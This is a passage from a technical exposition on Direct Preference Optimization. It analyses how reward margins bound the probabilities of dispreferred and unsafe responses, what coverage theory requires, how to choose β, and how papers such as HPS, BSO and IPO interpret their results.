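which is never more than 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.01 the error is at most about 1%. For p = 0.3 it can reach 43%, and for p = 0.9 the correct value can be almost ten times the shortcut. So the shortcut is accurate only for a response that was already rare. Any single text of ordinary length qualifies, but a kind of answer that the model gives often does not.

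The same margin can also come from raising the preferred response's reward by Δ. Every other response's probability is then divided by

1 + π*(y_w|x) × (exp(Δ/β) − 1)

where π* is the policy before the change. In the toy example this divisor is 30.5, so the dispreferred response falls from 0.3 to 0.0098, more than three times the 0.0029 that comes from lowering its own reward.

The result depends heavily on the preferred response's reference probability. If that had been 0.0001 instead of 0.2, the divisor would have been 1.015. The preferred response would have become 146 times as likely and the margin would still have grown by 0.5, but the dispreferred response's probability would only have fallen from 0.300 to 0.296.

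The label on a pair doesn't determine which of the two rewards should change, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference. Comparing both responses with others could settle this. For example, if the dispreferred response also loses to a third response by a wide margin, while the preferred and third responses are about equally good, then the dispreferred response is the unusual one and its reward should be lowered.

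The table lists these cases for the toy prompt, plus one in which the preferred response falls to a tenth of its reference probability. Every policy in the table has a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response falls to a tenth | 0.0200 | 0.0002 | 0.9798 |
| Preferred response keeps its probability | 0.2000 | 0.0020 | 0.7980 |
| Optimal, dispreferred response's reward lowered | 0.2849 | 0.0029 | 0.7122 |
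| Optimal, preferred response's reward raised | 0.9738 | 0.0098 | 0.0164 |
| No probability left for the third response | 0.9900 | 0.0100 | 0 |

All five policies make the dispreferred response rare, but its probability varies by a factor of 50, and the rest of the model's behaviour varies even more. The policy in the top row is least likely to give the dispreferred response, but it almost always gives the third response instead, and the label on the pair contains no information about whether that response is good.

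### Assumption: pairs drawn afresh from the reference model

One more result needs no knowledge of what happened to the preferred responses, but it concerns averages and depends on where the pairs came from. Draw responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this identity, multiplied by β, to explain why implicit rewards tend to fall during DPO. They write it for a model's next action in a given state, but the same algebra applies to whole responses. The identity follows from the definition of KL divergence and holds for any policy, optimal or not. Its KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order to the penalty in the RLHF objective, so it averages over the reference model's responses rather than the policy's.

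The KL divergence between the reference model and the policy is positive whenever they differ, so responses drawn from the reference model then lose log probability on average. The policy can raise the probability of some responses only by lowering that of others, and the losses reduce the average log probability more than the gains increase it.

Now draw two responses to each prompt from the reference model and let a judge decide which is preferred. The judge's choice affects which response goes by which name, but not the sum of the two implicit rewards. Writing E for the average over such pairs and prompts, and KL for the average divergence,

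E[r̂(x, y_w)] + E[r̂(x, y_l)] = −2β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

E[r̂(x, y_w)] − E[r̂(x, y_l)] = E[M]

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving gives

E[r̂(x, y_l)] = −E[M]/2 − β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) ≤ −E[M]/2

The mean implicit reward of the dispreferred responses is therefore at most minus half the mean margin. If the mean margin for such pairs were 5 and β were 0.1, the dispreferred responses would have lost an average of at least 25 nats of log-probability.

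The toy policy (0.2849, 0.0029, 0.7122) can be used to check the bound. Suppose the judge rejects the dispreferred response whenever it appears beside a different one. This happens in 42% of the pairs, each with a margin of 0.5. The margin is zero in the other pairs, so the average margin is 0.21 and the bound is −0.105. The KL divergence is 1.146 nats, which at β = 0.1 lowers the mean reward by another 0.115. The mean implicit reward of the dispreferred responses is therefore −0.22, which is below the bound.

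The result requires responses sampled afresh from the reference model. It may fail for the training data, even if those pairs originally came from the reference model, because a policy can raise the probability of both responses in a pair it has trained on. The sampling must also follow the reference model's own probabilities. A lower sampling temperature, a rule that excludes unlikely tokens, or a filter that keeps only pairs with a clear difference in quality would change the average. Pairs that combine a strong model's answer with a weak model's, as in Olmo 3, do not meet the sampling requirement.

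Even with suitable pairs, the bound applies to the average over dispreferred responses, not to each one. If one response in ten loses 250 nats and the other nine remain just as probable as before, the average loss is still 25 nats.

### What HPS optimises

Zou and colleagues used a demanding version of the margin in their method, HPS. For each prompt, HPS has one preferred response and a list of dispreferred ones scored by an outside reward model. At each training step, it samples one dispreferred response with probability proportional to exp(γ × score). A large positive γ favours "hard" responses, which score nearly as well as the preferred one. Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the easy comparisons came first.

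Their theorem on the hardest dispreferred response concerns the limit in which the list is very long and training uses only the hardest response on it. Minimising the loss in this limit is the same as maximising

r(x, y_w) − max_j r(x, y_j)

where y_j runs over the dispreferred responses. This is the margin over the closest competitor. Every other response on the list has a margin at least as large, so the ceiling K/(1 + K), with this margin in it and the right reference probabilities, applies to each of them. An ordinary DPO pair offers no such guarantee about the responses it leaves out.

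The link between HPS and this limit is weaker than the paper suggests. As γ grows, HPS concentrates on the response with the highest score from the outside reward model. The theorem requires the response with the highest implicit reward, and the proof treats the two as the same. Suppose that the outside model gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, while their implicit rewards are 0 and 1. HPS then concentrates on A, although B is the closest competitor under the policy. The theorem holds if the same response has both the highest score and the highest implicit reward. The limiting loss is also linear in the margin, so it has a minimum only because Zou and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded.

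Neither problem affects the step from margins to probabilities, because the theorem covers only margins over listed responses. The conclusion that the model will generate much less harmful text rests on the intuition about a fixed reward, but training on the HPS loss does not hold the preferred response's reward fixed.

### What the HPS experiments measured

The experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, which also served as the reference model. The two datasets were HH-RLHF, which contains conversations that people labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains single questions and answers with a focus on safety. Zou and colleagues added 100 responses per prompt from another Llama 3 model that had already gone through DPO. They trained with β = 0.1 and compared HPS with ordinary DPO, among other methods:

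| Measure | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, HPS | PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO | PKU-SafeRLHF, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported margin | 0.349 | 2.723 | −5.441 | −5.359 |
| Score from a separate reward model | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| BLEU (overlap with the preferred answer's wording) | 0.230 | 0.232 | 0.306 | 0.306 |

On HH-RLHF the margin grew nearly eightfold while the separate reward model's score hardly moved. The same thing happened when the number of responses per prompt increased from 5 to 100. The margin of HPS rose from 0.600 to 2.723, while the reward model's score went from 0.431 to 0.430.

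Their formula for this margin leaves out β, although their definition of the reward includes it, so they report the log-ratio gap in nats. Most other work multiplies this gap by β. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the margin that way, and the code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO returns rewards with β included. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids the confusion by giving the log-ratio difference its own symbol and multiplying it by β in a separate step.

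Whether the reported margin includes β changes the conclusion. As a log-ratio gap, 2.723 means that the dispreferred response has become about 15 times less probable relative to the preferred one, as a geometric average over the pairs. A reader who assumed that the figure included β would divide by 0.1, get a gap of 27 nats and conclude that the factor was more than 500 billion. In the usual convention, which includes β, the HPS margin on HH-RLHF is 0.27 and the DPO margin is 0.035.

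The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to reconcile with the argument. A gap of −5.359 means that the probability of the dispreferred response relative to the preferred one is about 210 times what it was under the reference model, although the training data was meant to lower it. HPS and DPO give almost the same result here. The models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF also had negative margins on HH-RLHF, while those trained on HH-RLHF had positive margins on both datasets.

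Zou and colleagues interpret the negative margins of some competing methods as a sign that those methods are more likely to produce harmful outputs. By that standard, their own model would have become more harmful than the one it started from. The identity doesn't support this inference either. With a gap of −5.359, the dispreferred response became less likely if the preferred response's log-probability fell by more than 5.359 nats, and more likely if it fell by less or rose. The main results report the gap but not the two log-ratios, so they don't show which happened.

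There is better evidence that HPS improved the answers overall. Twenty people rated responses to 30 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.93 for HPS, 3.82 for DPO and 3.63 for the starting model. The paper gives no margin of error. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rated HPS above DPO on 59% of the HH-RLHF prompts and below it on 14%, with ties on the rest. On PKU-SafeRLHF the figures were 56% and 11%, even though the reward margins there were negative and nearly equal.

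None of these figures measures how often a model produces harmful output. The raters' instructions listed safety as one of four criteria, alongside correctness, helpfulness and clarity, but the paper reports only overall quality. For the automatic measures, Zou and colleagues sampled five responses per method and kept only the highest-scoring one, which would hide the problem if a model gave one harmful answer in every five.

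## When the bound is informative for long responses and whole kinds of response

The ceiling K/(1 + K) is useful on a toy prompt, where a single response can have a probability of 0.3. Real responses are far less probable, so the ceiling can hold for them even if training did not reduce their probability.

If two 200-token responses each have a reference probability of e^−200, and training with β = 0.1 produces a margin of 5, the log-ratio gap is 50 nats. Because the reference probabilities are equal, K is e^−50, and the ceiling is almost the same, about 2 × 10^−22. The reference probability is only about 10^−87, so the dispreferred response could become e^150 times as probable as before without exceeding the ceiling.

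For example, the log-probability of the preferred response might rise by 100 nats, bringing its probability to e^−100, and that of the dispreferred response by 50 nats, bringing its probability to e^−150. The margin is 0.1 × (100 − 50) = 5, as required, but the dispreferred response has become 5 × 10^21 times as probable as it was.

The ceiling is below the dispreferred response's reference probability only when

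M/β > log((1 − π_ref(y_l|x)) / π_ref(y_w|x))

For long responses the numerator is nearly 1, so the gap has to exceed −log π_ref(y_w|x) for the bound to be informative. In this example that is 200 nats, or a margin of 20. The required margin grows with length, so a 400-token response with the same average log probability of −1 nat per token would need a margin of 40. The average margin of 3.80 for zephyr-7b-beta corresponds to a gap of only 38 nats, on pairs whose dispreferred responses had an average reference log probability of about −257.

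### A bound for a whole kind of answer

Since the colleague who must approve the model is worried about a kind of answer in any wording, what matters is the total probability of a set B of bad responses:

π(B|x) = Σ_{y ∈ B} π(y|x)

Adding up the ceilings for single texts doesn't give a useful limit on this total. If bad answers made up 40% of the reference model's output and each had a probability of e^−200, there would be about e^199 of them. If the ceiling for each were e^−50, the ceilings would add up to about e^149, which is far above 1, the highest possible probability.

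Comparing whole sets works better. Let G be a set of good responses that has no member in common with B, and suppose that every response g in G has a margin of at least M over every response b in B. By the definition of the margin, each such pair satisfies

π_θ(b|x) × π_ref(g|x) ≤ π_θ(g|x) × π_ref(b|x) × exp(−M/β)

Summing over all the pairs replaces each probability with the total for its set:

π_θ(B|x) × π_ref(G|x) ≤ π_θ(G|x) × π_ref(B|x) × exp(−M/β)

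Since π_θ(G|x) is at most 1, it follows that

π_θ(B|x) ≤ [π_ref(B|x) / π_ref(G|x)] × exp(−M/β)

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, and the smallest gap is 5 nats. The bound is (0.4/0.6) × 0.0067, or about 0.0045. Bad answers drop from two in five to fewer than one in 200, and at β = 0.1 a gap of 5 nats is a minimum margin of only 0.5. Response length no longer matters, because the total probability of each set is not tiny even when the responses in it are long. If G and B together include every possible response, any positive minimum margin guarantees that bad answers have become less common.

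If G contained only a few ideal answers, with a total reference probability of 0.01, the same gap would give a much weaker bound of 0.27. A broader G lowers the bound but requires more responses to beat every member of B.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a case in which the bound on the odds is exact. A checker rewards correct outputs with 1 and incorrect ones with 0, so under the optimal policy every correct output has a margin of exactly 1 over every incorrect one. Summing the optimal probabilities of the correct and incorrect outputs separately shows that the odds of an incorrect output are the reference odds multiplied by exp(−1/β). If 40% of the reference policy's outputs are incorrect and β = 0.2, the odds are again about 0.0045.

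A small total probability for B does not determine how probability is distributed within G. In one of Dymetman's examples, a policy is correct 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time, although that output had a probability of only 0.18 under the reference model. When β is small enough, this policy scores higher on the penalised objective than one that is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly all of the reference model's variety.

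### Average margins and exceptions

The set bound uses the smallest margin between the two sets, whereas training logs report an average. Summing over the pairs with their actual margins shows how much this matters:

π_θ(B|x) / π_θ(G|x) = [π_ref(B|x) / π_ref(G|x)] × E[exp(−M(g, b)/β)]

Here M(g, b) is the margin of g over b, and E is the average over good responses drawn from the policy and bad ones drawn from the reference model. Because the exponential is taken before averaging, the pairs with the smallest margins contribute most to the average. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average, so putting the average margin into the formula gives a lower bound on the odds of a bad answer. The colleague needs an upper bound.

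The table keeps the reference probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4 and assumes that all good responses have the same log-ratio. The percentages of bad responses are weighted by reference probability.

| Gap between good and bad responses, nats | Average gap | Probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for all bad responses | 5 | 0.0045 |
| 50 for 99% of them, 0 for the other 1% | 49.5 | 0.0066 |
| 50 for 99% of them, −3 for the other 1% | 49.5 | 0.12 |

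The average gap in the bottom row is almost ten times that in the top row, but bad answers are 26 times as common. The exceptions make up 0.4% of the reference model's answers and 12% of the trained model's.

Zou and colleagues report that their method improved the average margin on HH-RLHF by 89%, but their theorem concerns only the closest competitor. A few bad responses with negative margins would hardly change this average.

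In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) calculated the exact total probability of all bad outputs to a prompt. They could do this because the outputs were short. They had DistilGPT2, a small language model, continue the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A continuation was bad if it contained anything from a list of mostly swear words.

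All the training methods reached nearly the same average reward, but they left different amounts of probability on the bad set. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. Zhao and colleagues had expected this, since training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when that output turns up in a sample. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, and it kept reducing the probability of the bad set. The experiment did not use DPO, but the fixed list of pairs used in DPO also gives no direct signal about bad responses missing from it.

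Zhao and colleagues point out that a failure in one answer per million is a serious risk for a system that handles billions of queries. Lowering the set bound from 0.0045 to one in a million would require a minimum gap of 13.4 nats, or a margin of 1.34 at β = 0.1.

### Responses that appear in no pair

DPO computes margins only for the pairs in its dataset, often one pair per prompt. The set bound needs a margin for every combination of a good and a bad response, including paraphrases that nobody has written down.

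Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one can scale the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor, and spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way, without changing the margins or the loss. The same was true of the single pair in the toy dataset.

Suppose that the third response in the toy prompt is a rewording of the dispreferred one. Both then belong to B, and the reference model gives a bad answer 80% of the time. One of the policies with a margin of 0.5 gave the preferred, dispreferred and third responses probabilities of 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.9798. The dispreferred response has almost disappeared, but the model now gives a bad answer 98% of the time. The preferred response's margin over the rewording is −0.30, but the training log would not include this margin.

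In a real network, the probabilities of a response and its paraphrase are unlikely to change independently, because they depend on mostly the same parameters. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and found that a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more probable, while unrelated responses hardly changed. This kind of generalisation could extend the margin on a labelled pair to its paraphrases. Testing this requires scoring responses that were not used in training.

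### What coverage theory requires

Theorists study this problem under the name of coverage, which describes how well the sampled data represent the responses a policy might give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO needs a strong form called global coverage, which requires a constant C_glo such that no policy gives any response more than C_glo times its reference probability. If the policy can be any distribution, it could give the same response every time, so C_glo must be at least 1/π_ref(y|x) for the rarest response. If that response has a reference probability of e^−200, C_glo must be at least e^200.

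Global coverage is also sufficient. Let ε be the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses drawn from the reference model, after fixing the constant β log Z(x). Song and colleagues show that DPO's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most proportional to C_glo × √ε. If C_glo is e^200, ε would have to be below about e^−400 for this bound to be useful. Like the ceiling for a single long text, the bound gives no practical assurance unless something else restricts the policy.

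Their proof that DPO can fail without global coverage uses a reference model that splits all its probability between two responses, leaving none for a third. If the true rewards are zero, β is 0.1, and the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both of the first two responses, then each loses 9.5% of its probability and the third gains what they lose. The margin between the first two is still exactly right, but the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

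A language model would give the third response a small probability. If that probability were e^−200, the KL divergence would be 18.7 nats and the penalty would be 1.9 in units of reward, which is still large for a reward error of 0.01.

Song and colleagues say that RLHF with a separate, bounded reward model needs a weaker condition because it samples from the policy during training. If the third response started to appear in 9.5% of the samples, the KL penalty would push it back down. Their theorem therefore requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They acknowledge that the constant can still be enormous. If a text has probability e^−200 under the reference model, a policy that produces it 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 20 nats, even though it makes that text roughly e^198 times as probable.

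Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds the missing check to DPO by estimating the KL divergence from unlabelled samples of the current policy and penalising it. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a divergence of 49 nats, compared with 69 for DPO, and a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4%. These figures show that the extra term reduces drift and improves overall quality, but they don't measure how often any particular kind of bad answer occurs.

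Their paper also explains how DPO can do well with incomplete data. Suppose the policy represents each response with two features: (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C. Suppose also that log-ratios are linear in these features. If training opens a gap of 3 nats between B and C, it must also open a gap of 3 nats between A and B, even though A appears in no preference pair. This helps if A is the best response. But if the features track length, and B won because C was too short, training will favour A even if it is far too long.

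Later researchers have tried to reduce the coverage required. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty does too little to keep a policy away from responses that the data represent poorly. Their method, χPO, changes one line of the DPO loss to replace the logarithm in the implicit reward, so the factor exp(−M/β) does not apply to a χPO margin. The amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, rather than on the worst-covered policy.

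*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to pairs written by other, unknown models. Its method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that are reasonably probable under all of them. In the paper's experiments, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off when it combined enough policies. However, the proof treats every response as a separate item, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. That square is about 10^2000 for 200-token texts.

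Fresh samples can improve coverage during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that the worst-case error of any method limited to comparisons from the starting model shrinks slowly, at a rate that depends on that model's coverage. If DPO instead collects a large enough batch of new comparisons from the current policy in each round, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a simplified policy whose log-ratios are linear in known features. Still, fresh samples mostly consist of what the current policy tends to produce, so they may not include a rare kind of bad answer. Zhao and colleagues found the same difficulty with ordinary reinforcement learning.

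### An explicit penalty on unsafe responses

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, write a separation between safe and unsafe responses into the reward itself. They subtract a penalty C from the helpfulness reward of every unsafe response. Under the resulting optimal policy π*, the odds of an unsafe response y_l against a safe response y_w are

π*(y_l|x) / π*(y_w|x) = [π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × [P(y_l preferred to y_w) / P(y_w preferred to y_l)]^(1/β) × exp(−C/β)

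where the preferences concern helpfulness only. The last factor is the same for every safe–unsafe pair, so it carries over to whole sets: the penalty multiplies the total odds of an unsafe answer by exp(−C/β).

The comparison is with the optimal policy for helpfulness alone, which may be less safe than the reference model. Suppose that 40% of the reference model's answers are unsafe, that each unsafe answer is 0.3 more helpful than each safe one, and that β is 0.1. Without a penalty, 93% of the optimal policy's answers would be unsafe. A penalty of 0.5 reduces this to 8%, and a penalty of 0.8 reduces it to 0.45%. In the set bound, the minimum margin is the penalty C minus the largest helpfulness advantage of any unsafe response, which is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the larger penalty.

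The proof that BSO training reaches this optimum assumes Bradley–Terry preferences for helpfulness, a correct safe-or-unsafe label for each response, a network that can represent the optimal policy, and data that cover every possible response. The last assumption again implies that no paraphrase is missing from the data, but the training set, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, has about 27,000 pairs.

The practical version of BSO also differs from the formula. A large C made training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues use a moderate C, discard pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and swap the labels when the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe. Because the labels then favour the safe response in every remaining pair with one safe and one unsafe response, no finite margin minimises the loss on these pairs. C therefore changes the strength of the updates but no longer determines the final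 odds.

The main safety measure in the BSO experiments estimates the probability of a harmless answer, which a margin does not. It is the share of responses, one per test prompt, that a separate cost model rated as harmless. BSO improved both this share and the helpfulness score over earlier methods, on models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Among the values of C tested on the smaller model, from 5 to 50, 30 gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness. According to the formula, a larger C can only make unsafe answers rarer, but the results got worse from 40 upwards.

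## Choosing and interpreting the temperature

The bounds all depend on M/β, so the same margin can support very different conclusions at different temperatures. The effect of changing β depends on whether the margin, the judges' preferences or the amount of training is held fixed. Much of the conflicting advice about β comes from mixing up these cases.

### What β does at a given margin, at the optimum and during training

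For a given margin M, a smaller β means a larger change in probabilities. The ratio π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x) is exp(−M/β) times its value under the reference model. For a margin of 1, this factor is 0.000045 at β = 0.1, 0.14 at β = 0.5 and 0.37 at β = 1.

Now suppose that the judges' preferences stay the same and training reaches the ideal optimum. If a fraction p of judges prefer y_w, the DPO loss is lowest where σ(M) = p, which gives

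M = log(p / (1 − p))

This margin does not depend on β, but the change in the odds does. The odds of y_l against y_w are multiplied by

((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

| β | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 1.7 × 10^−5 | 1.1 × 10^−20 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.0 × 10^−4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.010 |

For p = 0.75, the ideal margin is 1.10 in every row. If the reference model gave both responses the same probability, the trained model would favour y_w by 3 to 1 at β = 1, matching the judges' preference, and by about 59,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

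β also affects how fast the policy moves, which matters because training stops after a limited number of steps. The gradient on a pair is proportional to β × σ(−M), which starts at β/2, so a larger β gives a larger initial gradient. It also makes the margin M grow faster, so the weight σ(−M) shrinks sooner.

A simplified model shows how these effects combine. Suppose that the log-ratio gap is the only adjustable number, every label favours y_w, and the steps are small. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, the margin after training satisfies M + e^M = 1 + β²t. Dividing the solution by β gives these gaps in nats:

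| t | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 11 | 6.9 |

The largest β changes the policy most in a short run but least in a long one. At t = 1,000 the logged margins, which are scaled by β, are 2.2, 5.5 and 6.9, and the run with the largest margin has changed the relative probabilities least.

Most developers use a version of Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor of β largely cancels, though the fading of σ(−M) does not. The factor still matters when developers combine DPO with another loss. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) adds a preference loss to supervised fine-tuning and uses β = 0.008. At the start of training, the gradient of the preference loss is at most about a tenth the size of the supervised gradient.

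### Why some texts call a large β aggressive

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, writes that a large β makes the policy move aggressively and risks forgetting, while a small one keeps it close to the reference. But a later guide to choosing β in the same book describes 0.01 as very aggressive and 0.5 as very conservative. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, agree with Roitman's first description, associating a large β with stronger updates and a small one with tighter anchoring. *TrueBrief* (2026), a paper on training small models to write faithful summaries, says the opposite.

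A large β makes the first updates larger, at least with plain gradient descent. But it also penalises divergence from the reference more heavily, so the ideal optimum is closer to the reference. The ideal margin is the same for every β, and a larger β needs a smaller log-ratio gap to reach it. This contradicts Roitman's explanation that a large β requires a large margin.

Both effects appear in He and colleagues' own gradient formula. They matter for the method because it gives each pair of responses a separate β. Three language models rate how much the two responses differ and how confident they are in the label. The method multiplies the two ratings and maps the result to a β between 0.03 and 0.3. It is meant to give a high β to pairs that differ by a serious error, such as a safety violation, and a low β to pairs that differ in style.

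If two pairs have the same log-ratio gap, the one with β = 0.3 has the larger gradient until the gap reaches about 10 nats, after which the one with β = 0.03 does. If 99% of judges prefer the safe answer in a pair with β = 0.3, the ideal gap is 15 nats. If 60% prefer one style to another in a pair with β = 0.03, it is 14 nats. A fully trained policy would therefore separate two answers with a minor difference in style almost as far as a safe answer and an unsafe one, which may not be what the designers wanted. In the experiments, the method improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for two of four models, compared with DPO using a tuned global β.

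Notation varies between papers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β instead of β, so a larger β there means weaker anchoring. The word "temperature" can also mislead. In the optimal policy, β divides the reward, as a temperature would. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the log-ratio gap, which is why Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) call it an inverse temperature in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*.

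### Unanimous labels and IPO

When every label favours y_w, as in any dataset with one label per pair, the ideal margin is infinite, and the probability of y_l goes to zero whatever β is. Collecting a few more labels may not prevent this. If 75% of all judges prefer y_w, three judges chosen at random will all pick it 42% of the time.

Azar and colleagues made this argument in the 2023 paper that introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO). According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they also observed that a separate reward model provides useful regularisation in practice, which DPO loses. This benefit depends on not fitting the reward model too closely to unanimous labels.

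IPO changes what the policy maximises. Hu and colleagues write its reward as the average probability that a response beats another one drawn from the reference model. This win rate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the implicit reward in DPO can grow until it outweighs the KL penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. The IPO loss on a pair is

(M/β − 1/(2β))²

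The IPO loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap is 1/(2β), which is a margin of 0.5, and it penalises larger gaps as well as smaller ones. The 0.5 is the difference between the two responses' win rates when every label favours y_w and the opponent is equally likely to be either response in the pair. Counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win, y_w has a win rate of 0.75 and y_l has 0.25. If only a fraction p of labels favour y_w, the best margin is p − 0.5. For p = 0.75 this is 0.25, compared with 1.10 for DPO.

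Roitman describes the DPO margin as settling around 1/(2β), but this is the IPO target for the log-ratio gap.

The finite target also stops the ceiling K/(1 + K) from shrinking towards zero. At the IPO target,

K = [π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × exp(−1/(2β))

For the toy prompt, where y_l has a reference probability of 0.3, the ceiling is 0.010 at β = 0.1, 0.36 at β = 0.5 and 0.48 at β = 1. The last two ceilings are above 0.3, so the probability of y_l need not fall at those values of β.

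IPO fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO does not keep the probability of each response close to the reference. The five toy policies with a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1 all have an IPO loss of zero, although the probability of y_l varies by a factor of 50 across them.

Reaching the target also does not necessarily make y_w more probable than y_l. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the gap of 1/(2β) must exceed any log-probability advantage that y_l has under the reference model. If the reference log probability of y_l is 47 nats higher than that of y_w, β must be below about 0.011.

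The target also applies only to the training pairs. Zou and colleagues trained an IPO model with β = 0.1, for which the target gap is 5 nats, but they report average gaps of −0.38 nats on HH-RLHF and −23.1 nats on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Two experiments with different values of β

Zou and colleagues also trained ordinary DPO and their own method, HPS, with five values of β. These are the results for ordinary DPO, with a column added for the margin in the usual convention:

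| β | KL estimate | Log-ratio gap, nats | Margin, with β included | Separate reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.46 | 0.349 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| 0.25 | 5.89 | −0.206 | −0.052 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | −0.239 | −0.120 | 0.430 |
| 0.75 | 3.00 | −0.264 | −0.198 | 0.428 |
| 1 | 2.04 | −0.308 | −0.308 | 0.430 |

The divergence falls by about three quarters between the smallest β and the largest, as expected from a stronger penalty, though it rises slightly between 0.5 and 0.75. Zou and colleagues estimated the divergence on preferred responses from the test set, whereas the KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so their estimate could differ from the divergence being penalised.

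The odds of y_l against y_w were about 30% lower than under the reference model at β = 0.1 and 36% higher at β = 1. The gaps therefore don't follow the formula for the ideal optimum. If every run had reached that optimum, the margin would be the same in each row, and the gap would shrink as β rose without changing sign. The score from the separate reward model hardly changed.

The sweep also largely limits the case for HPS to β = 0.1, where its gap was far larger than DPO's. At the other four values of β, the two methods' gaps differed by at most 0.06 nats, and at β = 1 the HPS gap was slightly smaller.

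An earlier experiment tried much smaller values. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 pairs. At the time, the developers of the open models Zephyr and Tulu 2 both used β = 0.1. The results for the model based on Mistral 7B were:

| β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Pairs where y_w has the higher implicit reward | Pairs where y_w is more probable |
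|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Lowering β barely changed how often the implicit reward ranked the pair correctly, but it greatly increased how often y_w became the more probable response. This is expected because the margin needed to reverse the reference model's ranking is proportional to β.

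The model with the best ranking of probabilities did not give the best answers. Its AlpacaEval 2 score dropped at β = 0.005, and the Tulu 2 model, which did best at β = 0.02, degenerated at 0.005. Liu and colleagues also found that a smaller β led to more extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens, which probably made training less stable.

### Methods that adapt β

No single β suits every pair, so several methods vary it during training or assign part of its role to another quantity. An early example is *β-DPO* (2024). In its experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, a higher β hurt results when the two responses were similar and helped when they were very different. The method therefore raises β for batches with a large average log-ratio gap and lowers it for batches with a small one.

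**Margin Adaptive DPO.** Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticises this rule for giving every pair in a mixed batch the same β, and for allowing β to become negative on difficult batches. The proposed alternative keeps β fixed and changes how much each pair counts. A separately trained reward model estimates the reward difference h, and a coefficient c is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones. The loss on each pair is then multiplied by

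σ(c × h) / σ(h)

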